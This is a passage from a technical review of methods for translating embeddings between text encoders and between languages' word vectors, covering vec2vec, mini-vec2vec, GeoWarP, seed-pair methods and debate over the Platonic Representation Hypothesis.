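Optimal transport, a comparison method that Jha and colleagues tried, gives an idea of how high the cosine between unrelated records is. From Granite to GTE on the medical records, it gave the correct record an average rank of 3,808, hardly better than the 4,096 expected by chance. Yet its average cosine with the correct record was 0.92, well above vec2vec's 0.85. The method had probably produced something close to the average of all the records each time. If vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.92 with their mean, the average cosine between two of them is 0.92², or about 0.85. By this estimate, vec2vec's translation was no more similar to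 the correct record than two randomly chosen records are to each other.

### Are medical records harder to tell apart?

Hospital records probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so accuracy might have fallen even if the translator was just as precise on medical text.

The encoders built on BERT provide a check, because their vectors can be compared without any translation.

| Direction, medical records | Untranslated top-1 | Top-1 after vec2vec |
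|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 98% | 54% |
| E5 to GTE | 98% | 60% |
| E5 to Stella | 86% | 46% |
| Stella to E5 | 59% | 51% |

The records are somewhat harder to tell apart than Wikipedia text. From Stella to E5, matching with untranslated vectors was 99% accurate on Wikipedia text but only 59% accurate on the records. However, in four of the six directions, vec2vec lost matches that the untranslated vectors had right. From GTE to E5, it lost nearly half of them.

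Granite and GTE have different backbones, so their raw vectors can't be compared in this way. But Granite's vectors are detailed enough for vec2vec to find the right record in GTR's space 60% of the time, and GTE's vectors are distinct enough for E5's vectors to match them 98% of the time. So the similarity of the records can't explain most of the fall to 8%.

That leaves two explanations. The translator may be inaccurate on medical text because its training data included little or none, and a neural network can behave unpredictably on inputs far from its training data. Or the two encoders may organise medical records differently, for example if one gives more weight to the diagnosis and the other to the treatment. In that case even the best possible translator would make many errors. Testing a translator trained on medical records would help separate these explanations, but Jha and colleagues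 trained all of theirs on Natural Questions.

The Granite-to-GTE translator had learned a good map for Wikipedia passages, but the same map failed on the records, so ordinary matching failure is an unlikely cause.

### Tweets, topics and diseases

Jha and colleagues read their results more favourably, describing the translator as "robust to (sometimes very) out-of-distribution inputs", meaning text unlike its training data. An average rank of 346 out of 8,192 is far better than chance. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to know roughly what a database contains, but it isn't enough to tell whether two vectors represent the same record.

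The results on tweets support the claim better. Top-1 accuracy between different backbones ranged from 53% to 100% and averaged 92%, although tweets contain slang and emojis that are rare in Wikipedia. But this test had only 800 candidates, so there were fewer wrong candidates to confuse with the correct match.

The average rank can be roughly corrected for this. From GTR to E5 it was 13.4, so about 1.6% of the other tweets were closer than the right one. At the same rate, the average rank among 8,192 tweets would be about 128, compared with 2.9 on Wikipedia text. Most other directions were much better, with an average rank below 1.4 among the 800 tweets in ten of the 14.

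Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated vectors keep enough meaning to label a text, using the medical records, which carry labels from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. They embedded every description with the target encoder and took the ten nearest to each translated record. A record counted as a success if at least one of the ten was correct.

Vectors translated between encoders with different backbones had a success rate of 9% to 36%, averaging 20%. Untranslated vectors averaged 9%, so the translator helped. But it lost most of the information about diseases, since the success rate was 76% to 100% when the same encoder embedded both the record and the descriptions, with no translation. Between encoders that share the BERT backbone, translated vectors did worse than untranslated ones in all six directions.

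The equivalent test on tweets used 19 broad topics and counted only the nearest topic as the answer. Translated vectors scored 24% to 37% between different backbones, about the same as the 24% to 34% the encoders scored without translation. Translation seems to preserve broad topics but to lose most specific diseases.

Jha and colleagues also point to "alveolar periostitis", a painful condition of the tooth socket. The term never appears in vec2vec's training data, yet translation preserves its meaning, which they take as evidence that the latent space is universal. The example does show that vec2vec can translate a concept whose name is absent from its training data. The term may well appear in the encoders' own, much larger training text, and vec2vec only has to carry over the position they gave it. But this is one chosen example from 2,673 labels, and the overall success rates are better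 evidence of how often translation preserves such concepts.

### Encoders that differ more

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. For the results below, Jha and colleagues used only its text encoder and again tested on Wikipedia passages with 8,192 candidates.

| Other encoder | From CLIP | Into CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 72% | 35% |
| Stella | 61% | 31% |
| GTR | 27% | 13% |
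| E5 | 1% | 1% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% |

Differences between what an encoder learns from captions and from ordinary text can't explain the zeros. Stella's and GTE's untranslated vectors match each other essentially every time, so translating a CLIP vector into Stella's space and comparing the result with GTE's vectors should work far better than 0%. A usable map from CLIP to GTE therefore probably existed, but vec2vec didn't find it.

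Jha and colleagues also translated between GTE and a Qwen encoder with 4 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as GTE. Qwen's vectors have 2,560 numbers, compared with 768 for GTE. Training took 20 days. Top-1 accuracy was 92% from GTE to Qwen and 88% in the other direction, so a large difference in size doesn't prevent translation. The test used Wikipedia text and only 1,024 candidates. The average rank from GTE to Qwen was 2.3, which would be about 11 among 8,192 candidates. That is worse than in any of the 14 directions between the smaller encoders with different backbones. Qwen also differs from GTE in design and training method, so size may not be the reason for the worse rank.

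The average cosine from GTE to Qwen was only 0.50, even though the translator matched 92% of the passages correctly.

Results for large encoders are more encouraging when the maps are fitted with known pairs. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that linear maps between encoders from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others preserved most of the accuracy in classifying texts, even when the maps were fitted on unrelated text. But sorting texts into a few categories, as with the tweet topics, requires much less precision than finding one text among thousands.

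### A simpler map that works better

Dar suspected that the adversarial networks were unnecessary. His 2025 method, mini-vec2vec, fits a linear map in three stages.

**Approximate matching.** The method subtracts each space's average vector from every vector in that space, then scales the vectors to length 1. It groups each encoder's sentences into 20 clusters, on the assumption that both collections contain similar themes even though they share no sentences. It then pairs clusters across the two spaces by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own space.

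Suppose the first encoder has clusters for medicine, biology and football. Medicine and biology have a similarity of 0.6, medicine and football 0.1, and biology and football 0. The second encoder has three unlabelled clusters, P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.55 between P and Q, 0.12 between P and R, and 0.05 between Q and R. The method searches for the pairing with the largest sum of products of corresponding similarities. Pairing medicine with P, biology with Q and football with R gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.342. Swapping medicine and biology gives 0.335.

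The difference is small enough that a little noise could produce the wrong pairing, so the method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. It then represents each sentence by its similarities to all 600 cluster centres, which makes sentences from the two encoders comparable even if some of the pairings are wrong.

The method pairs each sentence embedding from the first encoder with the average of the 50 embeddings from the second encoder whose descriptions are most similar. A Procrustes fit on these artificial pairs gives a rotation, which serves as a first map between the encoders.

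To refine this rotation, the method repeatedly maps a sample of sentences, finds their new neighbours in the target space, fits a new rotation and blends it with the previous map. It then does one last fit, using the centres of 500 clusters instead of individual sentences. The final map is linear and close to a rotation.

Dar took 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions and set aside 8,192 for testing, which left about 26,000 for each encoder. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 96% to 100% across the same 20 directions. From E5 to GTR, it was 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. The average cosines, measured after subtracting the average vector, were only 0.49 to 0.71.

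These results show that a nearly perfect linear map existed for every pair of encoders, at least on Wikipedia text, so most of vec2vec's errors there came from failing to find a good map, as with word vectors trained by different methods. Vec2vec's need for data probably also comes from its search method. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE training vectors from a million to 50,000, accuracy from GTE to GTR was still 81%, but with 10,000 it fell to 1%. Dar's method reached 98% in this direction with about 26,000 vectors from each encoder.

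Dar tested only on Natural Questions, so his results don't explain the failure on medical records. A linear map applies the same transformation across the whole space, which might make it more reliable than a neural network on unfamiliar text. But the linear map would also fail if the encoders organise medical text differently.

### Independent replication

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran both methods and added their own, GeoWarP. They used 250,000 passages from Natural Questions for each encoder and averaged five runs. The table gives the average rank of the correct passage among 8,192 candidates for four of their ten encoder pairs. A rank of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would average about 4,096.

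| Direction | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 3,449 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GTR to GTE | 4,332 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| GTR to E5 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Stella to GTE | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Vec2vec performed at or near chance on five of the ten pairs. Even from Stella to GTE, where the vectors match without translation, its translated vectors were on average closer to more than a thousand wrong passages than to the right one.

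Much of the apparent contradiction with the original results probably comes from how the two teams chose which runs to report. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, while Schnaus and colleagues averaged all five of theirs and trained on a quarter as many passages. In the original paper's own stability test, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data for a pair with the same backbone, but only 3 of 15 did for a pair with different backbones.

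Choosing the best run is difficult without known pairs, because nobody can measure the accuracy. Schnaus and colleagues argue that nothing indicates which run is good. However, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, found a usable indicator for some encoders. Their method rotates one cloud of vectors until its dense regions overlap with those of the other, and runs with better overlap were also more accurate. They could therefore restart it 50 times and keep the run with the best overlap. This worked for simple image classifiers, but aligning CLIP and fastText vectors often still required some known pairs.

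GeoWarP keeps mini-vec2vec's clusters but uses a better algorithm to pair them. On GTR and GTE, this change alone reduced the share of passages that were closer than the correct match from about 7% to almost zero, before any refinement. Schnaus and colleagues also tried the first step of Artetxe and colleagues' self-learning method, which matches words by their sorted lists of similarities. This step did no better than chance on text encoders, as one might expect when the two collections have no items in common.

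Schnaus and colleagues, like Dar, tested translation between text encoders only on Natural Questions. Their replication therefore confirms that the search was vec2vec's weak point on Wikipedia text, but they didn't repeat the test on medical records.

They also mapped images to captions, using encoders trained separately on images and on text. On average, 15% of the captions were closer to an image than its own caption, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. When the images and captions came from different datasets, the figure rose to 24%, mostly because of one way of producing the text vectors. The maps usually got the type of scene right but the details wrong.

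### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as evidence for a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the original hypothesis in 2024, and it also covers models that learn from different types of data, such as images and text. The strong version adds that models with the same objective and type of data share enough structure that a translation between their embeddings can be learned without paired examples.

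The results on Wikipedia text support this for the encoders tested. But critics have questioned how much structure models share, and their arguments are relevant to whether translation can preserve fine distinctions.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two common practices make large models look more alike than they are. One is using similarity measures that rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated vectors. The other is comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest score, which favours models with many layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled pairs.

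Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall geometry, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

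If they are right, a rotation would have limited accuracy even between very capable models, because rotations preserve distances. But the question is still open. Shi and colleagues showed that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

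Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is very detailed. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 images with captions. A collection that small may contain only a few other vehicles near an image of a car, so an image model and a language model can easily choose the same neighbours. In a larger collection, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

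Koepke and colleagues compared one image model with one language model. The two shared 13.5% of an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. This drop shows that tests with few candidates mostly measure broad categories, which is a reason for caution about results from the 800 tweets and the 1,024 passages in the Qwen test. It isn't evidence that two text encoders disagree, because the overlap between models trained on the same type of data stayed stable as the collection grew.

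Some of the similarity between models may also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike, with their average CKA falling from 0.864 to 0.612. The encoders built on BERT shared a backbone, which let their vectors match without translation, whatever they had learned about the world.

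Training can also make models more alike. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on nine languages. Their similarity on matching sentences rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while similarity on shuffled sentences stayed near zero. Models trained on different amounts of text were also recognisably similar. An English model trained on 1,000 megabytes was more like one trained on 100 megabytes of English than like any model of another language.

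Other critics object to the philosophical claim that alignment between models reveals an underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become aligned but rejects this conclusion, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Translation doesn't depend on who is right, because two models that share mistaken associations could still be easy to translate between.

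What a model learns to treat as similar may matter more. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves that certain models trained separately on different types of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that their training pairs (two inputs that a model learns to place close together) relate the same states of the world. The theorem covers an idealised kind of model, but it suggests why encoders might disagree on specialised text. If one encoder learned from pairs of records with the same diagnosis and another from pairs by the same doctor, they would learn different similarities, and no rotation could fully align their representations.

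## What restores accuracy, and for which words

The remedy that works shows what caused the errors. Seed translation pairs fix matching failures and better word vectors reduce sampling noise, but neither removes differences in how words are used.

### A few hundred known pairs

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, tested seed pairs on 15 languages, including Basque, Georgian, Korean and Thai. They mapped each language to every other, which gave 210 directions. The unsupervised runs used the self-learning method from Artetxe and colleagues, the most reliable unsupervised method at the time. They ran it five times in each direction and counted the direction as a failure only if all five runs scored close to zero.

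The unsupervised method failed in 87 of the 210 translation directions, including all 14 from Korean and all 14 from Thai. When the same procedure started from 500 or 1,000 dictionary pairs instead of an unsupervised initial guess, it never failed and scored higher than the unsupervised version in every direction. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 is perfect.

| Direction | No seeds | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
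|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian to Finnish | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| Korean to Turkish | 0.000 | 0.264 | 0.279 |
| Bulgarian to Basque | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.279 |
| Turkish to Thai | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The pairs help mainly by starting the search in the right place, as expected if the problem is a matching failure. From Bulgarian, a map fitted once on 1,000 pairs averaged 0.146 over the 14 target languages. Self-learning from the same pairs raised this to 0.341, and increasing the number of pairs to 5,000 added only another 0.02.

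Seeds also restored accuracy on mismatched corpora. When Vulić and colleagues repeated Søgaard and colleagues' test on three kinds of text, self-learning without seeds also failed on every mixed combination. With 500 seed pairs, or with identically spelled words as seeds, it worked well in every combination. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, also doubted that good maps can always be learned without much supervision.

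But a map that no longer fails can still be inaccurate. With 5,000 seed pairs and the best settings, mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.302 over all 210 directions. Top-1 accuracy can't exceed mean reciprocal rank, so on average, roughly 70% or more of the test words had a nearest neighbour that didn't match the dictionary translation. From Thai, the share was at least 84%. Some of these neighbours were probably synonyms of the correct translation, because the dictionary gave only one translation per word. The test words came directly after the 5,000 most frequent words in the dictionary, so the errors aren't confined to rare words.

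### Spaces that no rotation aligns

Those errors might remain because even the best rotation fits badly. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (2019), Patra, Moniz and colleagues measured this misfit with the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. This is roughly the largest gap between any word and its nearest neighbour in the other space, once the first space has been rotated to fit the second as well as possible. The exact value takes too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words in each language.

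They also introduced BLISS, a method that fits a linear map with three goals: the mapped vectors should be indistinguishable from genuine ones, the seed pairs should match, and the map should be close to a rotation. For the last goal, the method maps a vector x with W and back with Wᵀ. A rotation would return exactly x, so the method penalizes any difference, though the other two goals can outweigh this penalty.

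| English to | Distance | 2017 procedure, no seeds | BLISS, full seed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.17 | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.34 | 29.1% | 40.7% |
| Russian | 0.44 | 44.0% | 57.1% |
| Swedish | 0.46 | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| Korean | 0.92 | 5.1% | 39.9% |

Patra and colleagues concluded that rotations suit closely related languages and fail for distant ones. The Swedish result doesn't fit this well, because Swedish and English are both Germanic languages, yet their spaces are slightly further apart than those of English and Russian. The amount or kind of text may matter as much as the languages, as the later experiments with shrunken Wikipedias suggest. Korean can also be translated more accurately than its distance implies, since seeds raised its accuracy from 5% to 40%.

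Relaxing the rotation improved accuracy surprisingly little. One version of BLISS scores seed pairs by plain cosine similarity, so it can be compared fairly with a strict rotation fitted and refined on the same pairs. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 55.7% for Russian, stayed at 82.3% for Spanish and fell from 42.7% to 41.1% for Chinese. The better results in the table come from a version that also corrects for hubs while fitting the map.

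Adding pairs helped much more for Russian and Chinese than for Spanish. Going from 50 pairs to 5,000 raised BLISS's accuracy from 82.1% to 82.4% for Spanish, but from 39.3% to 52.1% for Russian and from 32.6% to 42.5% for Chinese. When the spaces match less well, each pair is a less reliable guide to the right map, so it takes more pairs to average out the error.

Seed pairs also corrected some confusions between closely related words. The unsupervised method translated "aunt" into Russian as "grandmother", "Uruguay" as "Argentina" and "comedian" as "actor", while BLISS, which uses them, got all three right. Unsupervised matching can align the cluster of countries as a whole but leave it slightly rotated, so that individual countries are mismatched. A few known pairs within the cluster prevent this.

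The remaining errors mostly involved words with several senses and words confused with their opposites. The maps sent "mature" to the French for "young", "afraid" to the Italian for "happy" and "unofficial" to the Italian for "an official". Numbers and proper names also went wrong. For example, "fourteen" became the German for "thirteen". A better map or more text probably won't fix these pairs, because opposites appear among the same neighbouring words. Training therefore puts them close together in both spaces, where a small error can swap them.

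### Training one space to resemble the other

Instead of bending the map, one can retrain one of the models. IsoVec, the 2022 method from Marchisio and colleagues that had brought modest gains on small news corpora, does this by minimising

(1 − β) × skip-gram loss + β × mismatch with the English space

where β sets how strongly training favours the English geometry. The best version with seeds starts each seed word at its English translation's position. During training it repeatedly finds the best rotation between the seed pairs and penalises the distance that remains. A version without seeds compares only the overall pattern of similarities. It lists the cosine similarities among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, sorts both lists and rewards a high correlation between them.

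The mismatch tests are more informative than the original gains. For these tests, the team kept its news corpora for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, but replaced the English news with web pages. It also trained the English vectors with the original word2vec program instead of its own version.

| | English news | English web pages | English web pages, IsoVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, with seeds | 15.2% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
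| Ukrainian, with seeds | 14.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Tamil, with seeds | 11.6% | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| Bengali, no seeds | 13.2% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Ukrainian, no seeds | 12.6% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Tamil, no seeds | 3.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

The corpus mismatch eliminated roughly three in ten of the correct translations with seeds and all of them without seeds, so most of the collapse without seeds was matching failure. IsoVec reversed both losses almost completely without any additional Bengali, Ukrainian or Tamil text, so a shortage of text can't explain the errors the mismatch added.

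The results with seeds need some caution, though, because starting several thousand words at their translations' positions copies part of the English space into the new one. If a seed word has different uses in the two corpora, the penalty would tend to hide the difference rather than resolve it.

More text can make matching harder. When the English side had about 2.7 billion words of news instead of 29 million, ordinary unsupervised accuracy for Ukrainian was zero. With seeds, accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 11.7% when the same program used the smaller English corpus. The English vectors had improved, but the unsupervised search could no longer match them to the Ukrainian ones. IsoVec raised unsupervised accuracy to 13.6%.

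This success did not extend to less common words. In a footnote, Marchisio and colleagues report that under the domain mismatch, accuracy was near zero on the development set they used to choose settings, "despite success on test set". The development set contained less common words than the test set, and they point to poorly trained vectors for rare words as the reason.

The words failed when they were both less common and from mismatched text. Rarity alone can't explain the failures, because without any mismatch the unsupervised map translated 10.8% of the Bengali development words and 10.5% of the Ukrainian ones correctly. The version of IsoVec without seeds directly adjusts only the 2,000 most frequent words, which may be why it didn't restore accuracy for these less common ones.

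### Building a vector from a few contexts

None of these methods gives a rare word more evidence. *A La Carte Embedding* (Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues, 2018) showed how to get more out of the little evidence there is by using the vectors of the words around the rare one, which are usually common and therefore well trained.

If the term f occurs in n contexts, its context vector is

u_f = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_w v_w

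where the first sum runs over the contexts c and the second over the words w in each context. The term's new vector is v_f = A·u_f. The matrix A comes from words that already have good vectors, by choosing the one that minimises

Σ_w α(c_w) ||v_w − A·u_w||²

Here c_w is the number of times a word occurs, and α gives common words more weight. One option is to ignore words that occur fewer than a set number of times. The method fits A once for each corpus and can then apply it to any new term.

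The matrix A is necessary because plain averages of context vectors are too similar to one another. Suppose each vector has two numbers, where the first is large for almost every word and the second is positive for finance words and negative for geology words. The context vectors of "escrow" average (0.9, 0.3) and those of "moraine" average (0.9, −0.3), so the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If A shrinks the first number to a tenth of its value, the similarity falls to −0.83.

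To test the method, the team removed every sentence containing any of 455 rare words from a Wikipedia corpus and trained word2vec on the rest. They then built vectors for the missing words from between 1 and 128 of the removed sentences, and compared the vectors' similarities with human ratings. The new vectors beat plain averaging and its variants, and eight sentences were enough to outperform the earlier methods. Retraining word2vec with the removed sentences included did better, reaching a correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings.

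In another test, the method built vectors for 300 words using only their definitions. It then looked for each word's original vector among the new vector's nearest neighbours, out of about 259,000 candidates.

| Method | Median rank of the original vector |
|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec training on the definition | 111,012 |
| Average of the definition's words | 3,381 |
| The same without words like "the" and "of" | 861 |
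| nonce2vec, a modified word2vec | 623 |
| À la carte | 165.5 |

The median rank of 165.5 means that, for half the words, a single sentence was enough to put the original vector within the closest 0.1% of the vocabulary, but that is still far from a correct translation. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.07, so the original vector came first for at most 7% of the words. A definition would probably place "escrow" among financial arrangements, but "deposit", "trust" and dozens of other terms could be closer to the learned vector than the word's original vector is.

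The method can also give "bank" one vector per sense if someone has labelled each context with the sense it uses. This would remove one of the main kinds of error that Patra and colleagues found.

Building a word's vector from its definition helps less when two models use the word differently. Two agents could each build a vector for "escrow" from the same definition, and those vectors would probably match better than the ones their models had learned. But the match would show only that the models agree on the words in the definition. If one model had learned to use "escrow" differently, the new vector would hide that difference.

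### Asking a language model for the translation

A language model that knows both languages can translate a word without a map between embedding spaces. Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023), in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, tested 18 models with prompts such as "The German word X in French is". They improved the prompts by adding five translations from a seed dictionary, choosing those whose source words were nearest to X in a fastText space.

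With 5,000 seed pairs, the best model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, correctly translated 60.2% of test words over 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian. The best mapping method reached 56.7% with the same pairs, and VecMap reached 51.0%. Without any pairs, LLaMA's lead over VecMap shrank to about two points, 48.7% to 46.6%.

Accuracy was 60.2% with neighbours as examples and 56.9% with random examples. The model mistranslated the Croatian *gušter* ("lizard") without examples but got it right when given five, all of them animals. The examples seem to supply the topic, much as a definition does for a rare word's vector. Sometimes they mislead the model, which then appears to copy a word from an example instead of translating.

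The words that prompting failed to fix were mainly from languages with less training text. With 1,000 seed pairs, the best mapping method averaged 43.4% across Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian, compared with 40.7% for prompting LLaMA. LLaMA dates from early 2023, so that gap may well have closed since. These averages also combine common and rare words, so they don't show whether prompting helps more with one or the other.

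The dictionary entries that *SLoW* supplies for rare words are ChatGPT's word-by-word translations, so a word that ChatGPT mistranslates would get a wrong entry.

Prompting helps with word lists, but two agents that use it have to exchange text instead of comparing vectors. It does show that a word can still be translatable when a map fails to translate it.

### Known pairs for current text encoders

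Seed pairs are easy to produce for text encoders, because anyone with access to both encoders can embed the same passages with each. The number needed depends on the method. Maystre and colleagues found that a Procrustes map stopped improving at about 10,000 texts. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used far fewer, a total of 400 items in two sets, to align the internal vectors of five language models. With the vectors reduced to 100 dimensions, rotating all five models' vectors into a common space matched 91% of held-out items correctly in one set and 93% in the other, compared with 82% and 85% for separate linear maps between each pair of models.

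Even 15 pairs can be enough if a method uses them only as a starting point. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the task of finding vectors that belong to the same document in two databases made with different encoders, where 30% of all the documents appear in both. The encoders included recent ones from OpenAI, Mistral and Qwen.

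Distances between documents in one encoder's space predicted those in another's well when the documents were close together, with a correlation above 0.8 in one collection, but the correlation was close to zero for documents far apart. A proof for an idealised encoder also shows that short distances should match up to a constant factor.

One method describes each document by its distances to a few known pairs, or anchors. If a vector in one space is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 away from three anchors, and a vector in the other space is 0.36, 0.60 and 0.72 away from them, the distances differ only by a factor of 1.2, so the two vectors probably match. The method repeats this with many small sets of anchors and counts how often each match comes up. Frequent matches become new anchors for the next round.

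With 15 seed pairs, the new method's F1 score was between 80% and 88% on five combinations of encoders and documents. Procrustes scored 2% to 19% with the same pairs, as expected, since 15 pairs can't determine a rotation in hundreds of dimensions. Without the rounds that add new anchors, the new method's score fell to about 2%. Doubling the seeds to 30 barely changed the full method's score, although Procrustes improved from 9% to 40% on the collection where Chen and colleagues compared them.

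Vec2vec may have failed on medical records because the translator was inaccurate on unfamiliar text, or because the encoders organised such text differently. Chen and colleagues also used specialised collections, including scientific abstracts and financial questions. Two encoders that arranged financial text in unrelated ways could not have produced an F1 score of 80% on it. An inaccurate translator therefore looks like the more likely explanation, at least for recent encoders, though hospital records may differ from financial questions.

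There is little evidence on whether a map fitted on general text also works on specialised text. Maystre and colleagues fitted each map on documents from the collection they then searched. One collection was research on COVID-19, so their results show that a rotation can work on specialised text when the pairs come from that text. Chen and colleagues report that linking stayed robust with seeds from a different dataset, but their method shifts from relying on those seeds to relying on anchors from the new collection as it runs.

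The closest test used the internal vectors of language models instead of text encoders. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found that a detector for malicious prompts carried over better to unfamiliar text when the map was fitted on sentences from four domains instead of one. Maps that more closely fitted the sentences they were trained on did worse. For two agents discussing a contract, it makes sense to fit the map on contracts.

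In a collection of 5.4 million documents, Chen and colleagues found only 69% of the shared documents, though 94% of the links they proposed were correct. Documents with no anchor nearby should be the hardest to link, because only short distances are reliable.

The wrong candidates in these tests were other documents, usually on different subjects. Two versions of a clause that differ only in whether they say "escrow" or "deposit" would have much closer embeddings, so a map could match millions of documents correctly and still confuse the two versions.

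## Abstract and concrete words compared across languages and models

Words such as "justice", "duty" and "reasonable" are common in most training text, so a shortage of text is unlikely to make them hard to translate. They might be hard because nobody can point at what they describe, which leaves communities freer to use them in their own ways.

Two large studies of word vectors tested whether abstract words match less well across languages than concrete words, and their results conflict. Both used concreteness ratings, which are people's average judgements of how far a word refers to something the senses can perceive.

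### How a semantic alignment score works

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages, using fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. They compared a word's similarities to other words in its own language with its translation's similarities to words in the other language, without mapping one vector space onto another. For "beautiful" and the French *beau*, the procedure has four steps.

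1. Find the 100 English words closest to "beautiful", using only words with a known French translation.
2. Look up how similar the translation of each neighbour is to *beau*.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of similarities.
4. Do the same starting from the neighbours of *beau*, and average the two correlations.

Thompson and colleagues give the figures for the three nearest English neighbours, which are enough to show the arithmetic.

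| Neighbour | Similarity to "beautiful" | Translation | Similarity to *beau* |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | *multicolore* | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | *aimer* | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | *fin* | 0.20 |

The English similarities average 0.53 and differ from that average by 0.02, 0 and −0.02. The French ones average 0.247 and differ from it by −0.027, 0.073 and −0.047. Multiplying the two differences in each row and adding the products gives 0.0004. The squared differences sum to 0.0008 for English and 0.00827 for French, and the square root of the product of these sums is 0.00257. The correlation is 0.0004/0.00257, or 0.16.

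The other direction can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the nearest neighbours of *beau* were *joli* ("pretty"), *temps* ("weather", as in *beau temps*) and *charmant* ("charming"), with similarities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. If their English translations had similarities to "beautiful" of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.35, the correlation would be 0.50. The semantic alignment score would then be the average of 0.16 and 0.50, or 0.33.

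All three French similarities in the table are much lower than the English ones, but this alone does not affect the correlation, which depends only on whether the same neighbours are relatively close in both languages. If each French figure were exactly 0.3 below its English counterpart, the correlation would be 1.

Sampling noise and differences in how words are used can both lower the score, but matching failure can't, because the method doesn't fit a map between the embedding spaces. The score is also a weak guide to single words. It correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how closely 201 Dutch and English translations correspond, and at 0.29 with similar ratings of 192 Japanese and English pairs. When Thompson and colleagues averaged the Dutch and English pairs by topic, the correlation rose to 0.60.

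### Two studies with conflicting results

Thompson and colleagues expected concrete words to align best if languages simply label a world everyone perceives alike. They found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment (p = 0.33).

| Words | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned number, time and kinship words | 0.49–0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
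| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

Words for days of the week are abstract, but they align far better across languages than the concrete word "feather". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to tightly organised systems, so a word's place in such a system would matter more than its concreteness. Words for close relatives, for example, differ mainly in gender and generation. Similarly, "five" and "ten" are related in almost the same way as Spanish *cinco* and *diez* because both languages count in tens.

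Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached a different result, finding that 35 languages agreed more on the distances between concrete words than on those between abstract words. They sorted almost 40,000 rated English words into ten equal groups by concreteness and drew 1,000 at random from each group. They translated these 10,000 words with Google Translate and used word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia to measure the distance between every pair of words within each group. For each group, they correlated the distances in one language with those in another and averaged the correlations over all 595 pairs of languages. Across the ten groups, the correlation between concreteness and this average was 0.82.

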